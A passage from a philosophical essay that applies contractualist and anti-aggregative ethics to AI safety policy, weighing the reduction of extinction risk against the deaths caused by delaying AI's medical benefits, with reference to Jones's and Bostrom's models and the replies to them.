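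This partly answers Curran's point that there will probably be no victims. In all 1,000 imagined worlds, even those without a catastrophe, each citizen can complain that the government left her exposed to a risk it could have reduced. This also strengthens the case for the tax, because a taxpayer gets a lower risk for her $1,210 even if no catastrophe happens.

Whether it is strong enough to compete with a patient's complaint is less clear. Suikkanen considers a choice between rescuing Gareth, a trapped miner, and spending the same money on safety measures that would cut other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the measures would save two people on average, and Suikkanen would rescue Gareth. If left to die, Gareth could complain both that he lost his life and that he can't rely on others' assurances of help. Suikkanen would choose the measures if there were a million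 other miners, in which case they would save 20,000 people on average.

But each miner's risk falls by the same two percentage points in both cases, so it is hard to see why any of them should have a stronger complaint when there are a million. Suikkanen answers that we are choosing general principles, and a principle of always rescuing known victims, even when tens of thousands of others will die, exposes each person to many avoidable dangers over a lifetime. This reasoning could support the programme. If a government turned down an equally effective programme every decade for 50 years, a person alive throughout would face an extra risk of about 1 in 360, which is still much less than the two percentage points at stake for each miner.

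Suikkanen doesn't say how much weight a risk should have, and argues that some choice of weight will match whatever verdicts we find plausible when a larger group competes with one person. The view is therefore compatible with funding the programme, but it can't give an undecided finance minister a reason to do so.

Alec Walen combines the standpoints differently, using each for a different kind of case. Rüger discusses a hybrid of this sort, in which we judge ex ante when everyone faces the same risk and ex post when people's risks differ. Under this hybrid, a tax that improves everyone's prospects about equally would be acceptable. We would judge a choice between the programme and known patients ex post, and from that standpoint correlation weakens the citizens' claims.

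Rüger objects that the same case can fall into either category, depending on what people know. Before anyone knows who will need the expensive treatment, all citizens face roughly the same risks, and the hybrid favours the programme. Once the patients are known, the hybrid favours treating them, even though the expected number of people saved by each option hasn't changed.

Most philosophers who believe in individual rights think a government may violate them to prevent a moral catastrophe. Steuwer argues that contractualists who oppose aggregation can similarly set aside one person's stronger complaint when there are enough statistical victims. He does not say how many are enough. If 180,000 expected deaths are, a government could fund the programme and still refuse to add up small claims in ordinary decisions. But someone persuaded by Curran would reply that 180,000 is only an average,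 and that the government will almost certainly turn the patients away without saving anyone from a catastrophe.

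## When reducing risk means delaying AI's benefits

AI safety research costs money, but a government can use taxes to spread that cost across 330 million people so that nobody loses much. Slowing AI development may also lead to deaths. If advanced AI would produce new medical treatments, some people will die waiting for them, and taxes can't spread that loss across the population.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the usual argument for delay treats the shorter lives that delay would mean for people alive today as negligible compared with the importance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The present-generation case can't dismiss those shorter lives, because it counts only people alive today.

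### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before he modelled safety spending, Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In his simplest version, running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. He made up the risk figure for illustration. A year of life is worth about six times an average American's annual consumption, so the expected loss of life from another year of AI is equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should switch the AI off immediately.

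How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

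In a second version, society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, it faces the whole risk immediately and may also get a lower death rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
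| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Jones explains that longer life is measured in the same units as the risk of death, so it doesn't lose value as people get richer.

Jones assumes AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a discount rate of 1%, a life is worth 1/(1% + 0.5%) = 67 discounted years instead of 1/(1% + 1%) = 50. Losing a quarter of 67 leaves 50, so longer life alone justifies a 25% risk. Jones's planner also counts future births, but these affect only the discount rate in his formula, so the same cutoffs hold for people now alive if they discount at 1%.

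Jones doesn't consider waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the analysis with a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases Houlden tried, the pause did more harm than good because it delayed growth. It helped only when extra consumption stayed fairly valuable as people got richer and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The extension omits medical benefits, and including them would make waiting look worse.

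### The best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that humanity's long-term future makes extinction uniquely bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets that future aside and considers when people now alive should want superintelligence to be developed. He compares developing it to performing risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then beats never launching it if

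(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Developers can also delay a launch instead of giving it up. Each year of waiting allows more safety work, but some people die during it. In Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a failed launch by more than a person's chance of dying that year times the chance that the launch would succeed. He sets the yearly chance of dying at 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but a person's chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch is 2.5% × 80%, also two points, so a long delay isn't worthwhile. At a risk of 5%, waiting lowers the risk by only half a point, while the chance of dying and missing a successful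 launch is more than two points.

The table shows the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
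| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose some of their value as life gets longer | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 2.5% figure makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population and less than a third of the rate he uses. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, but the model applies a constant death rate from the first year. With the actual death rate, waiting a year at a 20% risk loses about 0.6 points and still gains two. The best delay in the basic model rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less allowing for the aging of today's population. Launching eventually would still be better than never launching, but the case for hurrying is much weaker.

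Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have a sufficiently capable system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, such a system is five years away. Once it exists, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for a few months, then 25% a year for another year. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause lasts about nine months.

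He also warns that a pause could backfire by moving development to less careful companies or to military projects, or by letting computing power build up for a sudden jump later. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. People care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending, he argued, but the model counts only the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who have more reason to hurry, and that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision. He added that he wouldn't endorse this way of valuing outcomes, all things considered.

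Another participant argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. This isn't quite right, because even under the simplest model, a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth 14 years, less than the 40 a person would give up. But a 5% chance is worth 70 years, so the gamble is worth taking under that model, and most people would surely refuse a 95% risk of immediate death on those terms.

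Some other participants pointed out that badly controlled AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death. Others pointed out that longevity research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes the objection closest to contractualism in *Full speed ahead!*. He faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks developers should get consent from a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent, he says, would amount to a ban. But majority consent wouldn't satisfy a contractualist, because the majority might have less to lose than the minority.

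### A dying patient's claim to speed

Jones, Bostrom and the replies don't discuss contractualism, so applying anti-aggregative views to delay goes beyond their arguments. Bostrom comes closest when he gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, though he still adds up the weighted interests. He concludes that this weighting favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people can't wait and poor people have less to lose. A contractualist who compares people one at a time may also favour the sick, simply because a sick person may have the most to lose from a delay.

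Suppose a country of 330 million can delay advanced AI by a year, and the extra safety work would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A million residents are seriously ill, and each has some chance of dying only because the delay made a cure come too late. These numbers are illustrative.

| Risk of catastrophe without delay | Chance that the delay costs a patient her cure | Stronger individual claim | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Expected deaths it causes |
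|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Patient's, 10 times as strong | 3.3 million | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | Healthy person's, twice as strong | 3.3 million | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | Patient's, 1,000 times as strong | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Patient's, 50 times as strong | 33,000 | 5,000 |

Adding up claims and comparing individuals both favour the delay if the risk of catastrophe is high and a cure is unlikely, and both favour speed if the risk is low and a cure is fairly likely.

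The approaches conflict when both probabilities are 10%. The delay prevents 33 times as many deaths as it causes, but each patient loses a 10% chance of survival, while each healthy person's chance of survival rises by only one percentage point. Someone who rejects all adding up must therefore oppose the delay. A partial aggregationist can support it because a healthy person's claim passes Curran's Sacrifice Test. She is surely permitted to refuse a 1-in-100 risk of death, even if accepting it would spare a stranger a 1-in-10 risk.

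The implications of partial aggregation are less clear when the catastrophe risk is 0.1% and the chance of losing a cure is 0.5%. The patient's claim is 50 times as strong, the same ratio as between Amy and her rivals in Fischer's example, where he would probably help Amy. But the delay would prevent more than six times as many deaths as it caused.

With a risk that low, many healthy people might not want the delay for themselves. It would lower each person's risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and an average person has about a 0.76% chance of dying in any year. If faster AI had even a 1-in-50 chance of preventing that death, that person would be better off without the delay.

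### Who would lose a cure

The patient closest to death doesn't necessarily have the strongest claim to faster AI development. Suppose AI would produce a cure in 2032 without the delay and in 2033 with it. Someone who dies in 2028 loses nothing from the delay, and neither does someone who would live until 2034 without the cure. The delay harms those who would die in the year between, and in 2026 hardly anyone can know that they are among them.

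This makes a 10% chance of losing a cure look high for a one-year delay. An 80-year-old might have a 6% chance of dying in that year, and AI might have a 50% chance of curing whatever would kill her. Avoiding the delay would then give her a 3% chance of being saved, which makes her claim to speed three times as strong as a healthy person's claim to a one-point cut in risk. For someone in their early twenties, whose yearly chance of dying is under 0.1% by Bostrom's figures, the claim to speed is tiny. Bostrom also expects that AI systems just short of full general intelligence wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, since many new treatments need long trials and then time to reach patients.

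Judging by outcomes can make the case for speed much stronger. If the cures are almost certain to work and one patient in ten would die waiting for them, the delay will cause about 100,000 deaths, and each person who dies has a full-strength complaint. On Curran's approach, a potential victim of the catastrophe has a complaint only a hundredth as strong, because the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the 10% is instead the chance that AI saves every patient, and otherwise it saves none, each patient's complaint is only a tenth as strong, and the comparison is the same as it was ex ante.

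Jones notes that for an individual, the death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, but that many people feel the two should not count the same. That feeling could make them less willing to gamble on AI. Curran discounts unlikely catastrophes, which has the opposite effect. If the common intuition is that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, contractualists can't easily appeal to it, because no individual loses more than her own life.

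However, contractualists can ask whether the government could achieve the same safety with less harm to the sick. It could delay the most capable general systems, exempt specialised medical AI, and pay for faster clinical trials. If that reduced a patient's chance of losing a cure from 10% to 0.5% while the risk of catastrophe stayed at 10%, a healthy person would have the strongest individual claim, and even someone who rejects all adding up could support the delay. A pause that merely moved development abroad would leave the patient without her cure and the healthy person no safer.
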